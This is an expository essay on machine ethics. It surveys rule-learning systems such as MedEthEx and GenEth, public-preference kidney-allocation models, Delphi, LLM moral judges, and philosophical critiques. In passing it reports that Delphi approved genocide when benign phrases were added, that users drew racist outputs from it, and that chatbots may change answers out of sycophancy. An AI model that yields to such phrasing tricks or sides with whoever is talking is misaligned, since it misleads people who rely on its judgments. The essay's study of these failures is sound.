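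From the cancer case to the antibiotic case, the differences in harm and benefit double, while the difference in autonomy grows only from 2 to 3. If autonomy has a positive weight, any weighted sum that favours trying again with the cancer patient must favour it even more strongly with the man who has the infection. The ethicists, however, would accept his refusal because it is fully autonomous. The first clause of the learned rule can express this judgment because it sets a threshold. Once the difference in autonomy reaches 3, the amount of harm no longer matters.

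The proof applies only to this scale, though, not to adding up in general. Suppose the programmer scores autonomy as 0 for trying again, 3 for accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous and 13 for accepting one that is. With weights of 2 for harm, 1 for benefit and 1 for autonomy, simply adding the weighted scores matches the learned rule in all 18 cases. Harm and benefit contribute at most 2 × 4 + 4 = 12, so a score of 13 always outweighs them. The original scale made full autonomy only one step better than partial autonomy, and the ethicists evidently think the gap is much larger. But a programmer would choose 13 only after learning that full autonomy outweighs everything else in this dilemma, a fact the threshold makes explicit.

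### When two cases contradict each other

Anderson and colleagues chose MedEthEx's duties and scales in advance. GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson introduced in 2014, starts with none and builds them from the cases that an ethicist enters. For each case, the ethicist names the relevant features, estimates how strongly each is present and gives a verdict. The program infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, and a duty to minimise a feature if it is present in the worse action or absent from the better one.

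This process works by finding contradictions. If two cases have the same features to the same degree, the same action cannot be right in one and wrong in the other. Anderson and Anderson's example is a car that can take control from its driver. Suppose an ethicist has recorded only two features, respect for the driver's autonomy and keeping to the speed limit, each on a scale from −1 to +1. A driver who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital should keep control, but one who is greatly exceeding the limit for no apparent reason should not. The two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts, so GenEth detects a contradiction.

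Unless one verdict was a mistake, the ethicist must have left something out. The ethicist can add a feature that separates the trip to hospital from the other trip, such as preventing imminent harm to people, or extend the scale for speeding to ±2, so that greatly exceeding the limit gets a different number from exceeding it a little. Anderson and Anderson's version of the example does both.

This gives the program a limited ability to correct the ethicists who train it. Someone who wants to keep both verdicts can usually find a difference between the cases, but has to name it, and others can then ask whether it is relevant. If two patients differed only in surname, naming that difference would expose the bias.

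The rule can still go wrong where no case has tested it. From six driving cases, GenEth produced a rule with five clauses. One clause makes an action preferable if it does better at keeping the car in its lane, whatever else it does, and another makes an action preferable if it does better at preventing imminent harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control, stay in the lane and hit her. Taking control satisfies the first clause and leaving the driver alone satisfies the second, so each action counts as better than the other. Anderson and Anderson admit that six cases cannot cover everything and expect further cases to refine the rule. Adding this one would force the program to restrict the lane clause, but someone has to think of the case first, ideally before it occurs in traffic.

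The rule's great advantage is that people can read it well enough to find such faults. A user can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it and dispute them. Anderson and Anderson compare the rule with the support vector machine, a common statistical technique that can also handle thresholds and other irregular patterns but provides almost no explanation for its answers. They add that statistical methods suit ethics badly because ethicists are known to agree on so few cases.

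### Testing the rules on other ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to compare a machine's answers with a person's. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the program's. Each of GenEth's dilemmas has two possible actions, so guessing would match about half.

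The figure needs some adjustment because one of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the program on every question. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21 of the 28 questions, or 85 per cent overall. About 60 per cent of the questions came from cases that the program had trained on, so they test whether outside ethicists share the verdicts that went into it. Only the remaining 11 or so test whether the rules extend correctly to new cases.

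Anderson and Anderson emphasise that a majority of the five ethicists sided with the program on every question. The ethicists were unanimous on 17 of the 28 questions, and the 17 dissenting answers were spread over the other 11. Since no question had more than two dissenters, six questions must have had two and five must have had one. All the dissenters were from outside the project, so on those six questions the four outside ethicists split evenly, and the project's own ethicist made the majority.

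Ethicists disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal or try again, which is MedEthEx's dilemma. Anderson and colleagues had chosen medicine partly because they thought ethicists agreed more there than in other applied fields. In the 2014 paper, Anderson and Anderson suggest that machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and that clearer wording would bring out the ethical features and raise agreement. Clearer wording probably would raise agreement, but a question that states exactly the features the program uses no longer tests whether ethicists would pick out those features themselves.

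### Learning from the public

A transplant surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg how he once had only a few minutes at 3 a.m. to decide which of his patients would get a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. A hospital ethics committee usually has more time, but its members can fall into groupthink and may not share the values of the public, who pay for public hospitals. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore propose a program that learns from ordinary people as well as from doctors and administrators.

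The researchers first ask people which features of a patient should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They then tidy up the answers, add features that ethicists have proposed and check the new list with other participants. In early surveys, almost everyone wanted to count urgency, waiting time and the chance of a successful transplant. The vast majority wanted to exclude race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs and wealth. Most also thought that smoking and alcohol or drug abuse should matter, but participants disagreed about mental health, criminal records and the number of people who depend on the patient.

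People are better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much each should count, so the next step is to present choices in which the features conflict. Participants see two patients and choose one, or toss a coin if they see no significant difference. Three features give three basic conflicts, because any one feature can favour one patient while the remaining two favour the other. If each feature favours one patient or the other, *k* features give 2^(*k*−1) − 1 conflicts, which is 511 for ten features and 524,287 for twenty, without counting variations in the size of the differences. The researchers therefore have to select the most informative conflicts.

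Machine learning then builds a model that predicts each participant's choices. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expect that the weight of one feature can depend on others. For example, many people think having five children is a reason to give a patient the kidney, but it may count for less or nothing if the patient has a conviction for child abuse. The researchers supply the features instead of letting the computer find patterns in participants' wording, because this takes less data and makes it easier to see why the model favours one patient.

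As described so far, the program would only reproduce the judgments people already make at their computers, including their mistakes. Unlike an opinion poll, the method is also meant to predict what they would choose without ignorance, confusion or bias.

The idea for handling ignorance comes from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers can give participants different amounts of information about kidney disease and transplants, measure how their choices change and predict what the less informed would have chosen with more information. To detect confusion, they can show participants patients who differ in three, six or nine features. If a participant gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the extra detail may have confused them. It is hard to be sure, because the other features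 may have changed how much that one should matter.

To remove bias, researchers first hide race, religion and other features that participants want to exclude. This is not enough, because a postal code can reveal much about a patient's race and wealth. Researchers can also compare how often black and white patients who are otherwise alike would get a kidney, then correct the model for any difference. To do so, they must keep the race data they hide from participants.

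A surgeon could train such a program on his own answers to hundreds of conflicts. If it disagreed with a choice he made at 3 a.m., he would have a reason to think again or ask for help. He might also be persuaded more by a corrected version of his own judgement than by a philosopher.

The proposal was still at an early stage in 2021, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of the corrections. The corrections also depend on people's own standards. If most participants had wanted religion to count, the survey would have given the researchers no reason to exclude it, although they could still have done so on other grounds. They accept this limit, because they want evidence of what people would think under better conditions and do not claim that this evidence settles what is right.

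A hospital would also need one policy instead of a separate model for each person. A BMJ blog post describes a later version of the method, from the book *Moral AI*, that corrects individual preferences and then combines them into a group judgement. How to combine them is a further moral choice. Suppose 60 per cent of people slightly prefer to give a kidney to the younger of two patients and 40 per cent strongly prefer the one who has waited longer. A majority vote favours the younger patient, but a method that counts the strength of preferences may favour the other.

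### Why trust the ethicists?

Any program that learns from verdicts can also learn the mistakes in them. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that an intuition is not an argument and that irrelevant details can sway people's moral intuitions. They add that professional ethicists' intuitions are not much different from anyone else's. The evidence for this is weak, as they partly concede, because the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not study their intuitions directly. Their best point is that people want self-driving cars largely because human drivers make mistakes, so it would be strange to build unreliable human judgement into the car's ethics.

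Hooker and Kim illustrate the problem with another of the Andersons' cases. A patient refuses to take a medicine on time, although it would make her slightly more comfortable. Should the system that reminds her notify a supervisor? The Andersons, following Buchanan and Brock, say it should not, because this would violate her autonomy. Hooker and Kim looked for a justification in Buchanan and Brock's book and found only a statement of opinion. In their own view, an action violates someone's autonomy only if it interferes with that person's plans, and telling the supervisor does not stop the patient from doing anything. It could violate her autonomy if she then lost privileges that she planned to use and had not consented to losing them.

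Many people would reply that reporting a patient against her wishes can be disrespectful even if it does not interfere with her plans. But the example exposes a weakness in the method, which is that the Andersons relied on ethicists for both the duty values and the verdicts. If an ethicist already thinks that notifying the supervisor is wrong, that opinion can affect the number entered for autonomy, and the rule will then appear to explain a verdict that helped to produce it.

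Hooker and Kim's other complaint about autonomy is less convincing. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, because this will raise its share price and benefit ten thousand shareholders. They argue that the Andersons could prevent this only by scoring the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, though −2 would be enough if there were one shareholder. That would be true of a program that adds up its scores, but a rule with thresholds can protect the manager however many people would benefit, just as MedEthEx's first clause protects a fully autonomous refusal however much harm will follow.

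In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a published discussion with two Greek philosophers, Michael Anderson defends the use of experts. He argues that people who have spent their careers studying ethics probably understand it better than others, whose everyday judgements are partial and inconsistent. Anderson and Anderson had written in 2007 that making ethical decisions every day does not make everyone an expert. The defence is most plausible for the skills that ethicists practise, such as noticing relevant features and catching contradictions. It is less obvious that ethicists know better than a patient how much a few more months of life are worth.

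The Andersons prefer Ross's duties to utilitarianism partly because duties allow "needed exceptions". *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* replies that this may beg the question against utilitarians, who doubt that the exceptions people usually make are justified. If a theory fails whenever it contradicts ethicists' verdicts, utilitarianism can never show that those verdicts are wrong. But the paper concedes that its own imagined utilitarian program, HedonMed, would also have to start from expert intuitions, and asks where else anyone could begin.

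The remaining dispute is whether anything can later overrule those intuitions. In HedonMed, new information about people's happiness could overrule them. In MedEthEx, the rule changes when a new verdict contradicts it. Hooker and Kim try to avoid intuitions altogether by testing whether an agent's reasons are consistent, much as Olson's Kantian program does, but people still have to describe the reasons and judge the facts.

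A program that learns from ethicists' agreement also has nothing to learn where they disagree. Anderson and Anderson accept this and argue that machines should not decide such cases. They add that ethicists can use GenEth to find the source of a disagreement, because two who enter the same case may find that they chose different features, gave them different degrees or weighed them differently. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine cannot always avoid deciding, since not choosing is itself a choice. This problem is serious for a car in traffic but less so for an adviser like MedEthEx, which can leave the decision to the doctor, although it then gives no help with the cases the doctor finds hardest.

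Anderson and colleagues discuss two ways to proceed when ethicists disagree. If the duties on each side are almost equal, Michael Anderson would let the machine pick either option when time runs out. That is reasonable for a near tie, but ethicists who disagree often think each other's answers are clearly wrong. For driverless cars, Susan Leigh Anderson has come to accept that the public should help decide what the car does when someone may die, and that designers should adopt the majority's view. Her main reason is that people would then be more willing to accept the cars, which she expects to cause fewer deaths than human drivers. That reason holds even if the majority's judgement is no better than the ethicists'.

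Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method still works without a consensus because it models each person separately. It could show the surgeon how many colleagues or members of the public would give the kidney to someone else, and which features of the patients would lead them to that choice.

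## Using language models as moral judges

MedEthEx, JEREMY and a Kantian logic can judge a case only after someone enters duty values, estimates of pleasure or a maxim, respectively. A language model can take the case in a nurse's own words. It can use details that MedEthEx has no input for, such as the nurse's remark that the patient's brother shares his faith but takes antibiotics. It can also suggest an option nobody listed, such as asking the brother to talk to the patient.

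This flexibility is the best argument for using language models as automated evaluators. They can also give reasons for their answers. A user who distrusts utilitarianism can ask a model to judge the same case by Kant's principle or Ross's duties and compare the results, whereas Icard and colleagues had to write separate rules for each theory.

Nobody can identify a language model's moral principles by inspecting its billions of parameters. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) would therefore judge these systems by their behaviour: whether their answers fit accepted moral norms, respond to context, come with reasons that people can assess, and improve after correction. A hospital choosing a doctor for its ethics committee similarly relies on how she has judged and explained past cases, because it cannot observe her moral reasoning directly. Brophy doubts that the systems understand morality,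 but thinks hospitals and other institutions could still use them with safeguards.

### Training a model on people's judgements

The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, released a moral judgement program called Delphi in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million examples, each pairing a short description with a judgement, such as "helping a friend" with "it's good" (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). About 87 per cent of the examples come from one earlier dataset, for which crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) read everyday situations and wrote rules of thumb, such as that running the blender at 5 a.m. is rude. That dataset contains only 292,000 rules, which Jiang and colleagues expanded by turning actions into questions, adding circumstances and reversing judgements. People therefore made far fewer than 1.7 million separate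 judgements.

Delphi is a version of UNICORN, a language model already trained on common-sense questions, that was adjusted to reproduce crowdworkers' moral judgements. Given a new description of an action, Delphi returns a label (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short phrase. Its answers can change with the circumstances. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

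Jiang and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.8 per cent on examples that Delphi had not seen, the average of 91.2 per cent for described actions and 94.3 per cent for statements to accept or reject. In both tests, three crowdworkers judged by majority whether each answer was plausible, so the figure measures how often raters found Delphi's answers plausible. When Jiang and colleagues instead compared Delphi's labels for described actions with the original ones, 80.4 per cent matched, rising to 93.5 per cent when they merged "good" with "up to the individual". A program that always gave the most common label would score 40.6 and 66.1 per cent on these two measures.

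*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored only 79.5 per cent and concludes that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. But the 2021 results suggest that part of the gap may come from models not knowing how these crowdworkers use their labels. The older GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent without examples and about 76 per cent, by the same measure, after seeing thirty, and thirty examples can hardly teach a model much about morality.

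In its best-known failure, Delphi labelled genocide as okay "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues explain that adding harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions can flip its judgment of a terrible one. Delphi also misjudges the norms of some cultures. For example, it labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean. The crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans.

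Delphi's training data also mix morality with manners, health and disgust. In *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (Nautilus, 2022), the cognitive scientist Jim Davies reports that Delphi answered "It's disgusting" to "getting a fecal transplant", an effective medical treatment, and "It's wrong" to "do something disgusting". Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture by citing psychologists who find no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. But a hospital needs some such line, because the right treatment can be disgusting.

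### Asking a general model

People who want moral advice from a machine today usually describe their problem to a general chatbot. Its developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it further to give answers that human raters prefer or that follow written principles. When a doctor describes the antibiotic case, the model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. The reply includes both a verdict and reasons, and the reasons can affect the verdict only if the model writes them first.

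MINT's research survey *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2025 study in which Samway and colleagues gave more than 50 models 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards.

Brophy accepts that a model's explanation may not show how it reached its answer, and proposes to judge explanations by a standard of "sound confabulation". This standard is reasonable for some purposes. If a model advises accepting the patient's refusal on the grounds that he understands the risk, the doctor can check whether he does, however the model produced that explanation. But she can't use the explanation to predict what the model will advise for the next patient, as she could with the clauses of MedEthEx's rule.

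The best-known evidence in favour of general models is *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 50 dilemmas that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had answered in The Ethicist, his New York Times advice column. Nine hundred Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. In an earlier experiment, 501 Americans also preferred the moral explanations of an older model, GPT-3.5, to those of other Americans.

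These experiments measured how good the advice seemed. Even the scores for "correct" were ratings from people who may have known less about the problem than Appiah did. The ratings are still useful, because people are unlikely to follow advice that strikes them as thoughtless. But bad advice can earn high ratings if it is warm and fluent, and these experiments cannot distinguish it from good advice.

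Other studies use different standards. According to MINT, experts wrote 23,018 criteria for MoReBench (2025) to assess reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. Models met 77.5 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent on logical reasoning. This is a harder test than winning public approval, though it grades the reasoning and allows several defensible conclusions. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) compared seven models with Reddit users on more than 10,000 personal conflicts. Llama 2 blamed the person telling the story in 79.2 per cent of cases, while Claude Haiku found that person not at fault in 86.9 per cent. The models' combined verdicts came close to the users' consensus, but agreement with Reddit users doesn't show that the verdicts were correct. Someone who asks only one model also gets that model's leaning.

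These results are for models from 2025 or earlier. Kilov and colleagues tested newer models in 2026, but measured how stable the models' answers were, not whether their verdicts were right.

### Scoring arguments on a written scale

A developer can also give a model a written scale and ask for a number. Readers can then see part of the standard being applied, and the scale can include instructions to ignore qualities that might sway a human rater. *JaleesBench* (2026) tests whether AI assistants give good counsel by Islamic standards. Its five-band scale comes from a hadith, a report of the Prophet Muhammad's words or deeds, and runs from −1 for harmful company to +1 for truthful and merciful counsel. An answer that approves of something forbidden belongs in the lowest band, however warm its tone. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score every answer separately. Disagreement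 between them can reveal an unclear scale, but agreement does not show that they are right, since both may make the same mistake.

The grading scale matters too. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models' grades agreed best with people's on a scale from 0 to 5. For moral questions, the researchers asked the model for one number to cover moral soundness, coherent reasoning and fit with shared values, and told it not to explain the number. This gives up one of the main advantages of language models, which is that they can explain their judgments.

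Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, built a debate system in which scores decide who wins an argument. Several copies of a language model defend different outlooks and challenge one another's claims. A separate adjudicator, also a language model, scores each challenge and each reply from 0 to 1, once for logic and once for ethics. The user chooses the ethical theory. An ethics score of 0 means that a position violates basic moral principles, 0.4 to 0.5 that it has some moral merit but notable gaps, and 1 that its moral reasoning is thorough and raises no concerns. The system then combines the two scores:

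total = (weight of logic × logic score) + (weight of ethics × ethics score)

The weights add up to 1. A side wins the exchange if its total leads by at least a set threshold; otherwise, the exchange counts as unresolved.

Suppose one agent holds that the doctor should accept the patient's refusal, and another objects that a second conversation costs little and might save his life. As an illustration, let the challenger score 0.8 for logic and 0.5 for ethics, the defender 0.6 and 0.8, and set the threshold at 0.1:

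| Weights | Challenger | Defender | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 0.80 | 0.60 | Challenge succeeds |
| Equal | 0.65 | 0.70 | Unresolved |
| Ethics only | 0.50 | 0.80 | Reply succeeds |

The result then changes the defender's position. After a successful challenge, the defender must weaken some part of it. After a successful reply, the system strengthens the part under attack, and after an unresolved exchange the defender must record an open question. The strength of the whole position, with *n* claims, is:

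strength = average strength of the claims × *n* / (*n* + 1)

Three claims of 0.7 give a position a strength of 0.7 × 3/4 = 0.525. If a challenge lowers one claim to 0.4, the average falls to 0.6 and the strength to 0.45.

This formula suits some moral arguments badly. A position with only one claim can never score above 0.5, even if that claim is certain, while four claims of 0.65 give 0.52. Someone who thinks the patient's autonomy settles the matter would therefore score lower than someone with four mediocre reasons. Under MedEthEx's rule, by contrast, full autonomy can decide the case alone.

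Giovannelli and Kent tested the weights in debates on whether free will exists, running ten for each setting. An agent that trusted only observable evidence won eight debates when only logic counted and all ten when the weights were equal. When only ethics counted, judged by a Kantian standard, an agent that also trusted faith won nine. The share of unresolved exchanges rose from 7.8 to 73.2 per cent, because the agents mostly argued about logic and gave the adjudicator little basis for choosing between them on ethics.

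Giovannelli and Kent wanted to show the effect of the chosen values, and they succeeded. But the ethics score favoured free will because moral responsibility seems to require it, which is a reason to hope free will exists but not evidence that it does. Ethics scores make more sense when the question is what someone should do. Even then, the adjudicator has to make a moral judgement to decide whether a reply deserves 0.5 or 0.8, and the formula only combines those judgements.

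### From what people think to what is right

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to the whole project of predicting moral judgements. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, they argue that even a perfect predictor would only reproduce the opinions that the people who supplied its data held at the time.

The way such models learn supports this. Suppose 60 of 100 people call an action wrong and 40 call it okay. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of *q*, the usual training method penalises it by

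−60 log *q* − 40 log(1 − *q*)

This penalty is smallest when *q* = 0.6. Training therefore rewards the model for matching the split, regardless of which group is right. If the program then prints only its most likely answer, the output omits the view of the 40 dissenters.

Talat and colleagues compare this with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close to the true weight. Anyone can check the weight of an ox, but they think it is a mistake to treat morality the same way. They point to prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe hold, and to the defence of slavery in the nineteenth century. A model that learned from those majorities could repeat their views as moral verdicts.

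Averaging people's moral judgments would be unreliable even if there were a right answer about slavery that nobody could measure. Guesses of an ox's weight average out because some are too high and others too low, whereas a shared prejudice pushes most answers in the same direction, and asking more people does not remove it. Brophy's test of fit with accepted norms has the same weakness, because a system in a slave-holding society could have passed it by approving of slavery. Brophy also wants systems to show "moral imagination", which could take them beyond their training data, but admits that this is hard to measure.

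Jiang and colleagues answered an earlier version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They say that Delphi describes moral beliefs. Its data support the claim that "people think abandoning babies is bad", not the claim that abandoning babies is bad. The World Values Survey has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981, and reporting them does not mean its researchers endorse them. Jiang and colleagues add that no system trained on many people's answers can represent every view at once.

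The comparison to a survey fits Delphi's data better than it fits the program. A survey reports how many people gave each answer, and where and when they gave it, while Delphi printed "It's wrong". The website added a disclaimer that its answers were extrapolated from a survey of US crowdworkers. After visitors drew racist and pro-genocidal answers from it, the site also made users tick three boxes before asking anything, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. With the disclaimer, a careful reader could take "It's wrong" as a prediction about American opinion. But Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi's predictions as a standard for choosing the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories.

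Inferring "it is wrong" from "these people think it is wrong" requires a further premise, such as that these people judge such cases well. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of Rawls's 1951 procedure. But they did not select crowdworkers by Rawls's tests of a competent judge, and many of the descriptions are only a few words long, which leaves little room for the careful inquiry he required.

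Delphi's developers agree that moral opinion needs correcting, and cite Rawls's later view that moral theory must "work from both ends", with principles and judgements correcting each other. One of their experiments combines Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The combined system splits a description into parts and rephrases it, then collects Delphi's labels and those that follow from the rules. It looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest conflicts among them. Delphi labelled "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, but this conflicted with several negative labels, so the combined system judged the action wrong.

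Adding Gert's rules raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent on a set of difficult, morally charged questions and lowered it by 2.0 per cent on the original data. The loss may not be a fault, since a program that corrects public opinion must sometimes disagree with it. But the correction is based on Gert's rules, and someone has to defend those by argument. Jiang and colleagues also relied on an outside standard in their test for bias. They counted any disagreement with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an error, though they acknowledge that not everyone accepts the Declaration.

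Talat and colleagues would rather leave such corrections to public debate, which helped to end slavery. They think a program that issues verdicts cuts that debate short. This criticism fits Delphi better than today's chatbots, because users could not reply to a Delphi verdict such as "It's rude". The antibiotic patient's family can tell a chatbot what it has overlooked, and it may change its answer, though perhaps only out of sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is talking to it. Even if the family's argument is good, the next family to ask will usually get an answer from a model that has no record of it.

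## The case that moral judgement is not a procedure

JEREMY, MedEthEx and Delphi reach their verdicts in different ways, but each follows a procedure. Some philosophers think no procedure can do the work of a good moral judge. One argument is that nobody can write down what a good person knows. Another is that a machine could give the right answer every time without doing so for moral reasons.

### What a kind person notices

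McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, begins with a kind person instead of a theory of right action. She reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and acts kindly for that reason. McDowell compares this ability to perception. It takes more than gentleness, because sometimes one person has a right to an action that will upset another, and a truly kind person can tell when the right matters more. Kindness therefore requires fairness and, by the same reasoning, every other virtue. On this view, nobody could fill in the autonomy column of MedEthEx's table properly without judging the whole case.

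McDowell's argument against moral codes has four steps:

1. A good person reliably judges what to do, even in situations she has not met before.
2. If her judgements came from a code, applying the code mechanically would always give her answers.
3. However carefully someone writes the code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong to her, and not because she has changed her mind.
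4. So her judgements do not come from a code.

Only the third step needs defending. McDowell cites Aristotle, who thought that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part, and adds that an unprejudiced reader should find a complete code implausible. Examples support his case better. The rule "Accept every fully autonomous refusal" works for a patient who refuses an antibiotic, unless his infection could spread to the rest of the ward. A programmer can add a duty to protect other patients, but the next patient may once have asked his doctor to keep pressing him if he ever refused treatment, and the programmer will have to add something else. Such cases make the third step plausible, but they do not prove that the additions never end.

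McDowell argues that moral judgement can be consistent without following a code. People expect a code partly because good judgement has to be consistent, and consistency seems to require a rule. He replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 continues the series correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is still doing the same thing. His earlier answers could not have ruled this out, because any finite run of correct answers is compatible with a later departure. People are nevertheless confident that others will continue with 1002. McDowell thinks this confidence rests on a shared human nature and way of life, including a shared sense of what is similar to what. If even arithmetic depends on these, moral judgement can too and still be consistent.

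This reply removes a reason to expect a moral code, but it does not show that no such code exists. It also cannot show that machines are unable to judge, because it applies equally to arithmetic, and a calculator can add 2 without sharing anyone's way of life.

McDowell also denies that a good person weighs reasons against each other. When courage requires staying in a dangerous place, he thinks that for a courageous person the reasons for staying "silence" the danger, so that in that situation it is no reason to leave. A weighted sum cannot work like this, since a feature with a weight always adds its amount to the total. MedEthEx's rule comes closer, because harm stops counting once the difference in autonomy reaches 3. But the rule fixes this in advance for every case, and McDowell thinks nobody can rank concerns before seeing the situations in which they will conflict. Someone who misses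 a party to comfort a friend needs to see that her friend's trouble is the fact that matters that night, and she can see this without ranking friends above parties in general.

However, "silencing" seems too strong a term for the hospital case. A doctor can rightly accept the patient's refusal and still think that the patient's likely death was a serious reason to ask again.

### When a reason changes sides

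Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines this as the view that whether an action is right depends on how its relevant features combine in the particular case, not on moral principles. Dancy thinks moral questions have right answers and that people can find them without principles. Marrone's critical article *A particularistic moral mind* (2021) attributes to him the claim that a person who acts morally is not a person who has moral principles.

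Dancy's main reason is that the same feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. Pleasure usually counts in an action's favour, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse.

This causes trouble for any program that adds up scores. Suppose a program gives an action 1 point if the person doing it enjoys it (*p* = 1) and takes away 3 points if it deliberately hurts someone (*h* = 1). The score is then *p* − 3*h*, and hurting someone for fun scores better than hurting them reluctantly. To reverse the effect of pleasure, the programmer has to add an interaction term, which applies only when both features are present:

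score = *p* − 3*h* − 2*ph*

| Action | Without the extra term | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, not enjoyed | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, enjoyed | 1 | 1 |
| Hurts someone, not enjoyed | −3 | −3 |
| Hurts someone, enjoyed | −2 | −4 |

Exceptions can have exceptions. A boxer may enjoy landing a punch, and this seems innocent because his opponent agreed to the fight. If *k* = 1 means that the person hurt has consented, the formula needs another term, + 2*phk*, to make pleasure count in favour again.

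Twenty yes-or-no features give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. If any group of features can interact, the formula needs that many weights. Someone who judged one combination a minute without a break would need almost two years to judge them all. Delphi's training examples outnumber these combinations, but 30 features would give more than a billion.

The problem affects learned rules as well as sums. GenEth, the Andersons' later program, learns rules whose clauses set only minimum values for how much better or worse an option does on each duty, so doing better on a duty can never count against an option. GenEth could deal with the torturer only if an ethicist recorded pleasure in cruelty as a separate feature to be minimised. That would work, but it would rely on the ethicist to notice that the torturer's pleasure makes the act worse rather than better.

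Dancy's point holds whether or not values are incommensurable (impossible to measure on a common scale). Even on a scale that everyone accepts, a feature can count for an option in one case and against it in another.

### How many exceptions are there?

A million combinations may not need a million separate judgements. Pleasure and deliberate hurt occur together in a quarter of them, so the single term −2*ph* corrects the score in all 262,144. If only pairs of features interact, 20 features need 211 weights, including a constant. If groups of three can interact too, they need 1,351, which is a lot for a committee to agree on but easy for a computer to handle.

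Anderson and Anderson rely on a pattern of this kind when they argue that rules can replace a long list of verdicts because the verdicts depend on a fairly small set of relevant features. But even a set as small as 20 features is not enough unless the features also interact in simple ways. They do in MedEthEx's dilemma, where four clauses cover 18 cases, but someone had already narrowed that dilemma to three duties and two options.

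The Canadian philosopher Marcello Guarini looks for a position between fixed weights and Dancy's particularism. He defends "contributory standards", which specify whether a feature counts for or against an action but not how much. Killing always counts against an action, for example, but other facts can make it count more or less. If bank robbers plan how to shoot the tellers, the planning makes the killing worse. In a just war of self-defence, planning may make killing less bad by keeping it within the laws of war.

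A standard like this can also fail to apply at all under certain conditions. Guarini asks whether the list of these conditions is "surveyable", meaning short enough for someone to use in reasoning. If it is not, a true principle about killing may still exist, but no one can use it as a guide.

That is a serious problem for a person who wants to live by principles, but a smaller one for a computer, which can apply a list of exceptions too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. A doctor could not check such a list, though, so the program would lose the main advantage of a written standard.

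### Jack, Jill and a neural network

Critics asked Dancy how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles. He suggested that artificial neural networks might show how. These programs learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. They follow mathematical rules, but nobody has to give them a moral rule.

Guarini tested the suggestion in his first experiment, published in 2006, which Wallach (2007) describes in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*. Guarini trained a network on 22 short cases, such as "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved" (permissible) and "Jack kills Jill; Jack makes lots of money" (impermissible). The network then classified another 38 cases fairly well. But it could become biased towards men or women if the training cases did not show Jack and Jill doing the same permissible and impermissible things. It also could not state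 a principle or give a reason for its answers, which Guarini thought a more complete moral agent would have to do.

The experiment shows that a network can classify simple moral cases without anyone stating a moral principle, but the network might have learned a principle that nobody wrote down. Guarini investigated this possibility with a later network, which he trained on 59 cases and tested on 267. Each case combined one of two people, one of two actions (killing or allowing to die) and various motives and consequences. The network received each case one phrase at a time.

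Some of the cases resemble an example by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson compares this to pregnancy after rape and argues that if you may disconnect yourself, abortion is permissible too. Guarini trained the network to judge the two kinds of case differently. Letting someone die to escape an imposed burden was permissible, but killing someone to escape one was not. The network classified all 33 test cases of each kind accordingly.

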